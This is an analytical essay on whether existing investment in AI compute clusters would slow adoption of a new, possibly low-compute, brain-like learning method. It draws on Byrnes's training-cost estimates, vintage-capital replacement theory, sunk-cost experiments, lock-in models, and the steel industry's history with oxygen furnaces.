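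A single 4090 would need more than seven years to perform 2 × 10²² operations, so Byrnes's guess of "many months" on one card requires further reductions in computation. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which could finish in about three weeks at full speed. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1.

Others who have studied the question think Byrnes is too optimistic about the hardware. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts based on brain-scale computing, argued that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a 4090 reaches its rated speed only in dense matrix multiplication, while the brain's operations are highly sparse. The same limitation could make spiking networks a poor fit for GPUs. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle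 that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force.

Byrnes's conclusion about capital can hold even if his estimate is far too low. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations would cost about $13,000. If the true number is 1,000 times higher, a training run would cost about $13 million, which a well-funded start-up could still pay. If the method also fit GPUs poorly and ran at one-fiftieth of the usual speed, the cost would rise to more than $600 million.

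### Why the brain might be a better guide than language models

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and people have used the same design to learn farming, physics and computer programming. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but the resulting simulations are still toy models. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple algorithm that nobody has found yet.

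The cortex shows that learning from one lifetime's experience is possible, but not that a GPU can do the same cheaply, since neurons combine memory and calculation in a way that GPUs do not. The small genome is also weaker evidence of a simple learning method than it may seem. One commenter pointed out that it could easily hold 20 separate innovations, all hard to discover.

Byrnes also argues that trends in the cost of training language models are weak evidence of what a different algorithm would cost to train. In a 2020 study of scaling, transformers and older recurrent networks improved at different rates as compute grew. If two kinds of neural network trained on the same text can differ in this way, a brain-like method could differ much more.

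His low estimate of the remaining research also depends on the claim that brain-like AI would not learn by imitating human text. Language models acquire many abilities quickly by imitation, but Byrnes thinks it is then unclear how to improve them much beyond existing human knowledge. People can create knowledge that nobody has shown them. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua developed a grammatical sign language without learning one from adults. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from nothing and passed human level without a change of method. Most of the difficulty would come before the system did anything useful, and very little would come after.

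Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers could combine a brain-like method with imitation to get useful results earlier. He also estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human. Byrnes thinks imitation would probably hinder the new method. Greenblatt's point is commercially plausible, though, because a company with a partly working method would have a strong incentive to make it useful with whatever data it had.

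### What would happen to the clusters

If Byrnes is right, the owners of large clusters could not block the method by refusing to rent out their machines, because researchers could buy enough chips themselves or rent them from many smaller suppliers. Researchers would not need the incumbents' money either. Byrnes expects low compute costs to free developers from the pressure to earn revenue quickly, because they would not have to keep raising money for more chips.

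The installed machines could still be very valuable for running the finished system, if there were enough demand to keep them busy. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. By his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy, one H100 could run about ten copies, if memory did not limit it. An inventor with ten H100s could run about 100 copies, while the owner of 100,000 could run about a million. An inventor who had trained the system without the incumbents' help would therefore still have a reason to rent machines from them or sell the system to them.

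Larger clusters could also still produce better systems. In his 2023 post, Byrnes considers the objection that an AI on a large cluster will almost always be more capable than one on a gaming PC. He answers that a human-level system on a PC could already cause a catastrophe. That is a reasonable answer about safety, but in a commercial market the better system may win most of the customers, even though cheap training would remove a barrier to entry.

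The date of discovery also affects how much existing capital is at risk. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will take 5 to 25 years to arrive. Astral Codex Ten uses the rule of thumb that the wait for the next advance will be about as long as the time since the last one. By this rule, the next advance as large as the transformer is about nine years away, with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three. On most of these dates, a new method would arrive after many of the servers bought in 2026 had reached the end of their planned life of about six years, although the buildings would remain.

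Until then, the incumbents' products give them strong protection. Byrnes says that a new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or revenue until it does things that language models cannot, and "LLMs can do a lot." He thinks it will likely be in a position like that of probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that model uncertainty, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but little wider following. As language models improve, a new method also has to do more to beat them.

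### Objections to the low-compute view

If such a powerful algorithm existed, someone might already have found it. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely advance in sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and observes that no one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that people can overlook simple ideas and that hard problems can resist a long search, but not that a simple, powerful learning algorithm remains to be found. The failure to find one so far is limited evidence that none exists, because so much of the money and talent in AI goes to language models.

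A more serious problem for Byrnes is that research consumes compute. Greenblatt expects the first successful version to be inefficient and to run on a massive cluster. He thinks someone with far more hardware would train a system able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If clusters built for language models were idle by then, developers could use them to scale up quickly. In this scenario, the incumbents' capital would matter most just when the new method became valuable.

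Byrnes replies that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. A university group or start-up that found the method might improve it on its own machines before trying to adapt it to a huge cluster. He also expects researchers to fix the worst inefficiencies while the method is still an early prototype, since nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten. At $13,000 a run, 1,000 full-scale experiments would cost about $13 million. But the cost would be that low only if researchers found an efficient version early, and Byrnes is not sure they will.

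Another difficulty, suggested by the history of language models, is that some improvements become valuable only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments on important innovations from the period accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold. The same research group's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (MIT FutureTech), attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations that help more as compute increases. A team with a few GPUs might never see the advantage of such an innovation.

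Byrnes interprets the finding differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which he cited in a July 2026 update to *Foom & Doom 1*. If the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grew tenfold as models became larger, the usual accounting would count that as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had changed the transformer. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He sees this as a sign that researchers find most of the available efficiency soon after a new method appears.

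Better data accounts for some of the remaining progress. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), drawing on experience but giving no detailed evidence. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into a factor of eight from better data, six from cheaper hardware, five from learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software for the machines.

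Byrnes argues that a brain-like method would not depend on curated text and would need so little compute that researchers could test changes quickly. Both differences would make progress faster than it was for language models, but they are predictions about a method that does not exist. The history of language models therefore cannot confirm his forecast, and he calls the analogy weak evidence either way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats the importance of scale as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

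### Four questions that divide the three views

| Question | Capital entrenches | Capital is redeployed | Capital hardly matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does past spending affect choices? | Yes, because firms fear stranding their assets | Very little, because rivals would overtake a firm that waited | Perhaps, but outsiders can proceed anyway |
| What can the installed assets run? | Transformers well, a new method less efficiently | The new method, well enough to start at once | Very many copies of the finished system |
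| How fast do laboratories move after proof? | Slowly, if switching threatens their assets | Within months | Perhaps too late to matter, since superintelligence could follow within two years |
| Who funds the proof? | Few people, because scaling absorbs the money | Academics or start-ups at first, then laboratories | Anyone who can support a small research team |

Willingness to switch and suitable hardware do not always go together. A laboratory might ignore its past spending and still take years to switch because it had to wait for suitable chips. Another might own machines that ran the new method perfectly but reject it because its managers did not want to write off a product. An outsider would see only a delay in both cases, so the length of a delay cannot by itself show that sunk capital caused it.

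Proving that a method works also costs much more than the final training run. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work after the method first does something impressive, and he says researchers have not yet worked out how the cortex learns, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. Even if a method costs only $13,000 to train, finding it could take decades, and someone has to pay the researchers during that time, when they have little to show investors and language models keep improving.

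## When a firm should replace plant it has already paid for

A better method would arrive in an industry already full of working machines. Even a firm that ignored its sunk costs might keep many of them on the old method for years. W. E. G. Salter explained why in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), an early work of vintage-capital theory. In that theory, each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built.

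### Salter's replacement rule

The cost of a unit of work has two parts. The running cost covers electricity, repairs and staff. The capital cost covers the price of the machine, spread over the work it does in its lifetime, plus the return that investors require. A firm that keeps its old plant bears

old running cost + old capital cost

while a firm that replaces it bears

new running cost + new capital cost + old capital cost

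because scrapping a machine does not refund its price. The old capital cost appears in both sums and cancels out. The firm should therefore keep the old plant as long as

old running cost < new running cost + new capital cost

In an invented example, the old method costs 4 per unit of work to run, the new method costs 2, and new chips for either method add 3 in capital. A unit of work means the same useful result in every case.

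| Option | Running cost | Capital cost still to pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, existing chips | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| New method, new chips | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Old method, new chips | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| New method, existing chips (if they can run it) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the new method needs new chips, the firm keeps using its existing plant, because that costs 4 and replacing it costs 5. It puts all new capacity into the new method, which costs 5 there, compared with 7 for the old one. If the new method is compatible with the firm's existing chips, the firm switches them at once, because running the new method on them costs 2 and running the old one costs 4. If a low-compute method can do the training for 0.01 on any hardware, nobody will pay 4 to train the old way, and the owner of a large cluster has to find other work for it.

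The owner of the old plant still loses money in the ill-fitting case. Rashid (1991) explains in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity* that, in Salter's theory, competition brings the industry's price down to the full cost of the best new plant. Here the price falls from 7 to 5, and the old plant earns 1 above its running cost instead of the 3 its owner expected. If rivals bought the new chips, the owner would not recover the other 2 by refusing to buy them. Google DeepMind's point about stranded assets therefore applies mainly to a firm that could keep the new method to itself.

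The old plant's running cost also has to include its opportunity cost. Suppose that a data center cannot get more electricity, and that the old chips use one unit of electricity per unit of work while the new chips use half a unit. If each unit of electricity could earn an extra 2 in some other use, the cost per unit of work rises from 4 to 6 for the old plant and from 5 to 6 for the new one. If the electricity could earn more than that, the firm should remove working chips to make room for new ones. Salter described a similar effect of wages. He noted that the best British plants were about as productive as the best American ones, but that Britain kept many more outdated plants (quoted in Bardhan and Priale, 1996, *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model*). He thought this fitted with America's higher wages, which made old methods too expensive to continue.

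### The value of waiting

Buyers of AI chips expect better ones every year, which complicates the rule. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. If chips for the new method improved at that rate and their running cost stayed at 2, their capital cost would fall from 3 to about 2 within a year. Their full cost would then be about 4, and the firm would be close to scrapping its old plant.

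But a firm that buys this year gives up the chance to buy something better next year. Ming-Je Tang and Zenon Zannetos added this to the rule in the 1980s, along with the cost of switching, such as retraining staff. In the model of Tang and Zannetos, in *Strategic Implications of Critical Fixities Under Continuous Technological Change*, a firm should replace its plant when

old running cost − gain from waiting = new full cost + switching cost

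Suppose the value of waiting and the cost of switching are each 0.5 per unit of work (these figures are also invented). The new plant's full cost then has to fall to 3 before the firm scraps plant that costs 4 to run. If chips improve at the same rate as before, that takes about two years and nine months instead of one year.

Tang and Zannetos go further and argue that a firm may be right to keep outdated equipment even while it loses cash. This depends on their assumption that the firm must keep producing, but a laboratory could switch off its least efficient chips or rent them out. They also assume that new equipment lowers costs without improving the product. A better learning method would probably produce a better model, and customers might then refuse to pay even 4 for the old one's output.

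The most useful prediction for AI is leapfrogging. A firm that has just bought the latest equipment has little reason to buy the next kind, so a rival with older plant, or with none, is likely to move first. Amdahl, for example, entered the market for IBM-compatible mainframes using a type of circuit that IBM adopted ten years later. The main evidence comes from the steel industry. In AI, a laboratory whose chips were due for renewal might adopt a method poorly suited to current chips before a laboratory that had just filled its buildings with GPUs.

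### How growth shrinks the share of old plant

When an industry grows quickly, the machines it had before a new method arrived soon make up a small share of the total. If installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, machines more than one year old provide 40 percent of the computing power, and those more than two years old provide 16 percent (1/2.5²).

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated growth in quarterly chip sales at 2.5-fold, but installed compute grows at the same rate as sales only if sales have grown steadily for a long time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. Later in 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows how old the stock would be if each rate continued indefinitely, with a slower industry for comparison.

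| Yearly growth of installed compute | Over one year old | Over two years old | Over three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (slower industry) | 83% | 69% | 58% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% |

These shares assume that no chip is ever retired. Counting retirements would reduce the shares of older chips further, though Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, expects retirements to have only a small effect on the total. Individual laboratories can have even newer fleets. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At most about 24 percent of its compute was then over a year old, and at most about 6 percent was over two years old.

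If firms put all new capacity into a new method and compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the method would have 60 percent of the world's AI compute after one year and 84 percent after two, even if nobody scrapped an old chip. In the slower industry, it would have only 31 percent after two years. Some historical evidence supports the link between growth and newer equipment. Bardhan and Priale cite a study by Edward Wolff of seven rich countries over a century, in which the average age of the capital stock fell when the stock grew faster.

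Old plant makes up a larger share of a fleet's cost than of its computing power. If performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grows about 1.7-fold. At that rate, firms spent about 60 percent of the money more than a year ago and 36 percent more than two years ago, before depreciation. An owner could therefore have a mostly modern fleet and still face a large write-off.

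Growth also helps only after firms can buy hardware for the new method. If a method unsuited to GPUs needs a chip that takes two years to design, and firms keep buying GPUs at the present rate in the meantime, the stock of unsuitable chips would grow more than sixfold before the first suitable one arrived. Firms that saw the new chip coming would presumably buy fewer GPUs. Growth may also slow for other reasons. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI warns that capex may not continue to rise rapidly after 2026. If growth slowed, old plant would remain a larger share of the total stock for longer.

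### Existing profits and connected equipment

A firm may also hesitate because the new method would compete with something it already sells. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than someone with no existing profits to lose. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year and would earn 14 with a new method. If nobody else can enter the market, the method is worth only 4 a year to the monopolist, because the other 10 replaces what it already earns. To a newcomer who could take over the whole market, the method is worth the full 14. Economists call this the replacement effect. It depends on the firm's current profits, so it would apply equally to a monopolist that rented all its machines.

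Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an incumbent facing a possible rival has more at stake. Suppose a newcomer with the method would earn 7 and reduce the incumbent's profit to 3. The newcomer would pay up to 7 for exclusive rights to the method. The incumbent would pay up to 11 (14 minus 3), because a monopolist can earn more than two competitors together. It might then leave the method unused if adopting it cost more than the extra 4 it would earn. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that Arrow's result can still hold when nobody knows who will succeed first and the invention is good enough to capture the whole market. An incumbent may then do less research than a newcomer, because success would end its present profits sooner.

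Arrow's effect is weaker in AI than in his example, because several laboratories already compete, and none can count on keeping its profits if another adopts a better method. If a start-up's new method ran well on existing chips, an incumbent could outbid others for the start-up and use the method on its own clusters. Shelving the method would work only if no rival could rediscover it or hire someone who understood it. If the method needed different chips, the incumbent might have more time, because its rivals would need them too. If the method needed little compute, thousands of organizations could train a rival model once they knew how, so buying out one inventor would give little protection.

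Physical connections between machines can also delay a switch. Marvin Frankel argued in 1955 that a firm often cannot replace one part of its plant without altering others. The best-known example, from Thorstein Veblen, is the small coal wagon on British railways. Larger wagons would have carried coal more cheaply over long distances, but they did not fit the existing sidings and loading equipment. Colliery companies owned many of the wagons while the railways owned the track, so neither could easily get the full benefit of a change. Va Nee Van Vleck disputed the example in 1997. She found that small wagons suited delivering small loads close to customers, which saved expensive road transport, so equipment that looks obsolete to outsiders may still be useful.

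Frankel's point changes the worked example. Suppose that fitting the new chips into an existing building requires different cooling and networks, which add 2.5 per unit of work. The new method then costs 7.5 in that building, against 7 for more old-style chips. The firm should use the new method in new buildings, where it costs 5, but keep buying old-style chips to fill the space in its existing ones. When a new method fits existing buildings poorly, connected equipment can therefore affect what the firm buys as well as delay the scrapping of old plant. A compatible method avoids most of this cost because the chips, cooling and networks stay in place. A low-compute method needs so few training machines that the cost matters little.

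### Experiments on sunk costs

Everything so far assumes that managers ignore sunk costs. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether people do this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked 61 students to imagine buying a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, then discovering that both trips were on the same weekend. In the scenario, the students expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could not return either ticket. Thirty-three (54 percent) chose Michigan.

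A second experiment randomly assigned sixty people buying season tickets at a university theater to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price attended an average of 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 in each of the discount groups. Attendance did not differ significantly in the second half, which suggests that the effect of a past payment fades.

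Another of their questions comes closer to the choice an AI laboratory might face. Students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) would have spent the remaining research money to finish the plane. A different group, told of no earlier investment, considered spending $1 million on the same inferior plane, and only 10 of 60 (17 percent) agreed.

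Later studies generally find the sunk-cost effect, but its size varies a great deal. In the first Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples a related question about attending a football game in bad weather with a free or a paid-for ticket. People were keener to go if they had paid, but the difference was fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people search for treasure in a computer game after paying different amounts to reach each site, and found only small and inconsistent effects. David Ronayne and colleagues (2021) let participants earn a lottery ticket by working, then offered to exchange it for one that was better in every respect. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket, and people's tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of the effect.

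Responsibility for the original decision makes the bias stronger. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had 240 business students divide research money between two divisions of a company. Those who had chosen a division that then performed badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who believed someone else had made the choice gave it about $9 million. Staw and two co-authors later studied 132 Californian banks over nine years and found them more willing to recognize bad loans after senior managers had left. A chief executive who had personally promised investors that a cluster would pay for itself might be slow to admit that a method poorly suited to the cluster had made it outdated.

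Tang and Zannetos caution that continuing to invest in an old technology is not always a mistake. If a cheap improvement lowers the running cost of old plant from 4 to 3, a firm does better to make it than to spend 5 on new plant. The improvement also makes the next switch less attractive, because new plant must then beat a running cost of 3 instead of 4. An outsider cannot tell just from seeing a firm upgrade its old machines whether its managers have miscalculated.

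The sunk-cost bias would probably do the least harm with a compatible method, since managers could adopt it and still make full use of their chips, though they might remain attached to the old models or the research teams that built them. With a low-compute method, managers might keep training enormous models mainly to justify their cluster. That would be expensive for a firm whose rivals could take its customers, a pressure that participants in most of these experiments did not face.

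### Lock-in without sunk costs

A technology can persist even if nobody makes this kind of mistake. In a 1989 article, W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model of how this happens. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because suppliers improve it and users share what they learn. In one of Arthur's illustrations, the first person to adopt technology A gains 10, and the gain rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. The first to adopt technology B gains only 4, but the gain rises by 3 for every ten. The first buyer sensibly chooses A. That makes A more valuable to the next buyer and leaves B at 4, so every later buyer chooses A too. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it.

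In Arthur's main model, some buyers naturally prefer A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A when

A's lead in adoptions × benefit per adoption > the buyer's preference for B

If a buyer's preference for one technology is worth 5 and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value, a lead of more than 50 adoptions outweighs the preference. Sooner or later, chance gives one technology, possibly the worse one, such a lead, and from then on even buyers who prefer the other choose it.

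In Arthur's model, no one has sunk costs before choosing a technology. The leading technology persists because earlier buyers have contributed to it, for example through better software, cheaper production and more people with the right skills. The model therefore supports the hardware lottery better than it supports the claim that firms defend assets they have paid for.

Arthur's buyers are also small and make only one purchase each. A large buyer could accept early losses in return for later gains. If A already has 100 adoptions, the next buyer would gain 20 from A and 4 from B. If the gains continued to rise at the same rates, a firm planning more than 161 purchases would gain more in total by choosing B for all of them. If total adoptions grew 2.5-fold a year, the whole market would make 150 purchases in the next year and 375 in the year after. The later gains would therefore make up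 for the early losses during the second year, provided that a single firm, or a few acting together, could collect them. A large cloud company that designs chips and writes its own software is much better placed to collect those gains than Arthur's buyers are.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a more general objection in the 1990s. They accept that history affects which technology people use, and that people may later regret the result. But they call lock-in an economic failure only if people knew of a better alternative and could have switched to it at a cost below the benefit. They argue that this is rare because someone could profit by ending it. The owner of the better technology can offer discounts, rent it out on trial, or pay part of the cost of switching.

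Liebowitz and Margolis's best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented in 1985 as an example of inferior technology that survived through lock-in. The evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came largely from a wartime US Navy study, and Liebowitz and Margolis found reports that August Dvorak had helped to run it. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. Further training helped them less than it helped a comparison group on QWERTY. On this evidence, employers had little reason to switch to Dvorak.

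Discrediting one famous example of harmful lock-in does not show that such lock-in is rare, and the argument also depends on somebody being able to capture enough of the benefit of switching. A company selling specialized chips for an ill-fitting method plausibly could, because it would profit from every conversion and could subsidize the first customers. Lock-in would last longest if the new method's advantage were modest and many separate groups had to rewrite their software at the same time. A tenfold advantage would justify a great deal of rewriting. One laboratory could adopt a compatible method by changing its own training software, without waiting for the rest of the industry. A low-compute method would need even less cooperation, since a small group could train a model on ordinary machines and sell the results to people who did not care how it worked.

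Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies only after people know that the better method exists, because a seller cannot offer customers a discount on an algorithm that nobody has found. It therefore does not answer the hardware lottery argument.

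## How steelmakers and other heavy industries treated their old plant

After 1952, steelmakers faced a choice similar to one AI companies may face. A better process had been shown to work, but it required new equipment, and the old equipment still worked. Several large US firms kept their old furnaces for years, and at least one spent heavily on new furnaces of the old type. Critics such as Adams and Dirlam (1967), in *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation*, accused the biggest companies of lagging behind smaller US rivals and foreign firms. Sunk capital could explain the delay, but so could slow growth, uncertainty about the new process, or error.

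### The open hearth and the basic oxygen furnace

A steelworks that starts from iron ore makes molten iron in a blast furnace. This iron contains too much carbon, so a second furnace burns most of it off. In the early 1950s the second furnace was usually an open hearth, in which burning gas or oil heats a wide, shallow bath of metal from above. A batch took roughly six to nine hours. In a basic oxygen furnace, a pipe blows pure oxygen onto the metal in a deep vessel. The reaction supplies the heat, so the furnace needs no fuel, and a batch takes about 40 minutes.

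The oxygen furnace uses no fuel, so it cannot melt as much scrap as an open hearth. Canadian firms typically loaded it with 25 percent scrap, compared with 45 percent in an open hearth, according to *Scale and Process Innovation* (Buzacott 1980). Open hearths were therefore more competitive when scrap was cheap.

Two Austrian steelworks, at Linz and Donawitz, began using oxygen furnaces in 1952 and 1953. Dofasco, a Canadian company, followed in 1954, as did a small steelmaker in Michigan. Larger US firms took longer. Jones & Laughlin installed its first oxygen furnace in 1959, US Steel in 1963 and Bethlehem Steel in 1964, according to *The Decline of the Integrated Steel Industry* (Simcoe 2016). In Japan, oxygen furnaces made about 4 percent of the steel in 1957 and 55 percent in 1965, when the US share was 17 percent. By 1970 the shares were 79 percent in Japan and 48 percent in the United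 States. Open hearths still made 26 percent of US steel in 1973, according to *Crude Steel Production in 2015* (Wright 2016), and Steel Market Update (2019) dates the last US open-hearth steel to 1991.

### Keeping old furnaces and building new ones

These shares combine two decisions that the replacement rule separates, keeping an old furnace that the firm has already paid for and building another of the same type. In *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, a US Federal Trade Commission paper, Tarr (1980) concludes that scrapping modern open hearths did not pay, but that nobody should have built new ones after 1956.

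The first conclusion depends on how much the oxygen furnace saved in running costs. Tarr cites an estimate that the saving never exceeded $1.10 per ton, in 1968 dollars, while a new oxygen furnace cost about $18 per ton of yearly capacity. Even at that maximum saving, a furnace that lasted 20 years would return only about 2 percent a year. When scrap was cheap, the oxygen furnace could cost over $7 per ton more to run. Tarr also cites two US Steel employees who reached the same conclusion, though they had an interest in defending their company's record.

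Other estimates are much less favorable to the old furnaces. New Equipment Digest's *How the U.S. Squandered Its Steel Superiority* puts the saving in operating costs at 25 percent. Buzacott, using West German data from 1968, used a cost gap of 16 marks per ton, or about $4, before counting labor. A saving of $4 a year would return about 22 percent on the same $18 investment, and many firms would have done well to scrap working furnaces. Much of the disagreement arises because Buzacott assumed that the metal going into both furnaces cost the same, while the lower estimate depends on the price of scrap. Whether replacing a working furnace made financial sense probably varied from plant to plant.

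There is much less doubt about new furnaces. Studies for the United Nations in 1959 and 1962 advised against building any more open hearths, and three Latin American studies found that a new oxygen plant would make steel for 3 to 20 percent less. Tarr chose 1956 as the cutoff because the oxygen process had been in commercial use for four years by then.

Bethlehem's decision is the hardest to defend. In 1958, it built an open-hearth shop at Sparrows Point, Maryland, at a reported cost of $200 million. Its past spending on older furnaces cannot justify this, because the $200 million was not yet a sunk cost when Bethlehem made the decision. Bethlehem did have some reasons to be cautious about the oxygen process. One study cited by Tarr held that the process was not commercially proven until 1959. The vessels were also small, and Buzacott estimated that the largest two-vessel plant a firm could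 build in 1954–57 made half a million tons a year, so a giant company would have needed several. Bethlehem had also guaranteed its union in 1956 that new technology would not reduce the number of workers, which limited what it could save on labor. Still, two small companies had been running oxygen furnaces since 1954. Uncertainty explains Bethlehem's delay better than sunk capital does, but given the size of the investment, the decision also looks like a mistake.

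Bethlehem's next decision is easier to defend. In 1964, its first oxygen furnaces at Sparrows Point replaced open hearths that were 40 years old and presumably expensive to run. But its earlier choice had also left the company with a six-year-old open-hearth shop, which was much harder to justify scrapping. Sunk capital may therefore have prolonged the company's delay in switching to oxygen furnaces, though it had not caused the delay.

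The Soviet Union made a similar mistake even though it had no private owners who might fear a write-off. It began making steel with a version of the oxygen process in 1956, yet its 1959–65 plan assigned 79 percent of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. A Soviet steel official criticized this allocation in a trade journal in 1961, and the argument apparently reached Nikita Khrushchev, who told a party congress that oxygen furnaces would be cheaper to build and run. Tarr's statistical comparison of countries suggests that both central planning and government ownership slowed good decisions, though it could not reliably separate their effects.

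### Three neighbors with different furnaces

Firms within one country faced similar prices, so differences between them are better evidence of the effect of old plant. Buzacott modeled when each of Ontario's three large steelmakers should add and retire furnaces to minimize its costs over time, discounting future costs by about 15 percent a year. He then compared the model's schedules with what the firms did.

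| Company | First ordered oxygen furnaces | Open hearths when the process appeared | Share of Canadian steel, 1951 | Share, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dofasco | 1953 | Old and fully used | 10% | 23% |
| Algoma | 1956 | Recently enlarged, with spare capacity | 22% | 20% |
| Stelco | 1968 | Large new capacity added in 1952 | 35% | 39% |

Dofasco needed more capacity, and a blast furnace it had built in 1950 gave it more molten iron than it could refine. Dofasco was also small enough for the first oxygen vessels to suit it. Stelco's works were about a mile away, so it must have known about the process, but it didn't start up its own oxygen vessels until 1971. It had enough open hearths for several years of growth. In 1959, it decided to blow oxygen into them, which raised their capacity by about 40 percent, and to add one more, which opened in 1961.

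Buzacott concluded that none of the three behaved irrationally. For Stelco, however, the model supports that conclusion only if the running-cost gap was smaller than 16 marks per ton. The extra open hearth made sense only if the gap was below 12 marks, and the decision not to order oxygen furnaces in the mid-1960s only if it was below about 9. Buzacott gives plausible reasons for a smaller gap, including cheap Canadian oil and gas, and notes that Stelco lacked the blast-furnace capacity to feed oxygen furnaces until 1968. Stelco's decisions were therefore defensible, but not necessarily the best available. Buzacott himself thinks Stelco should probably have added oxygen to its open hearths in 1959 and waited before building another furnace.

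The harm from waiting was not obvious in the market. Dofasco more than doubled its share and overtook Algoma, but Stelco remained the largest producer. Buzacott thinks Dofasco's advantage in steelmaking, which is only one stage in producing and selling steel, was too small to threaten Stelco.

Evidence from the United States also suggests that firms considered the condition of individual plants. *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms* (Oster, 1982) used data on plants owned by several large companies. It found that firm size and the plant features that determined how profitable an oxygen furnace would be both helped explain when a firm adopted one. The role of size is disputed. Adams and Dirlam observed that the largest US firms were the slowest to adopt in the early years. Stephen Karlson (1986), who studied oxygen and electric furnaces as competing inventions, found no sign that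 large producers adopted more slowly. He did find a demonstration effect, with firms more likely to adopt a furnace after others had shown that it worked. A firm unsure about a new process would behave this way however much it had spent on the old one.

### What Japanese plants lost by switching

*Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2005) estimates how switching to oxygen furnaces affected productivity, or how much a plant produced from a given set of inputs. It uses yearly data on the output, fuel, labor and size of furnaces at 66 Japanese plants from 1957 to 1968. Workers became better at running a furnace with experience, but little of that experience helped them with a different type. When a plant switched to oxygen furnaces, its productivity fell by about 14 percent on the more cautious estimate (another method gave 58 percent) and took about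 three years to recover.

The Japanese plants switched anyway, because the new furnaces could produce far more steel from the same inputs. In a rough simulation, Nakamura and Ohashi estimated that without oxygen furnaces the industry's output would have grown 2.3 percent a year instead of 15.2 percent. They assumed firms would have added the same amount of open-hearth capacity at the same times, which probably exaggerates the difference.

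Japan also paid much less for the technology. Its government negotiated a single license for the whole industry that cost less than half a cent per ton of steel. North American firms were asked to pay 15 to 25 cents per ton. At 25 cents, the fee was nearly a quarter of the largest saving in running costs that Tarr reports, so the fee alone might have kept some old furnaces in use.

The better Japanese plants tended to switch from open hearths first, soon after their productivity with them had peaked. This complicates Tang and Zannetos's prediction that firms with outdated equipment would leapfrog those with modern equipment. Dofasco fits the prediction better. In Japan, the advantage of competent workers and managers may have outweighed the disadvantage of already having good open hearths.

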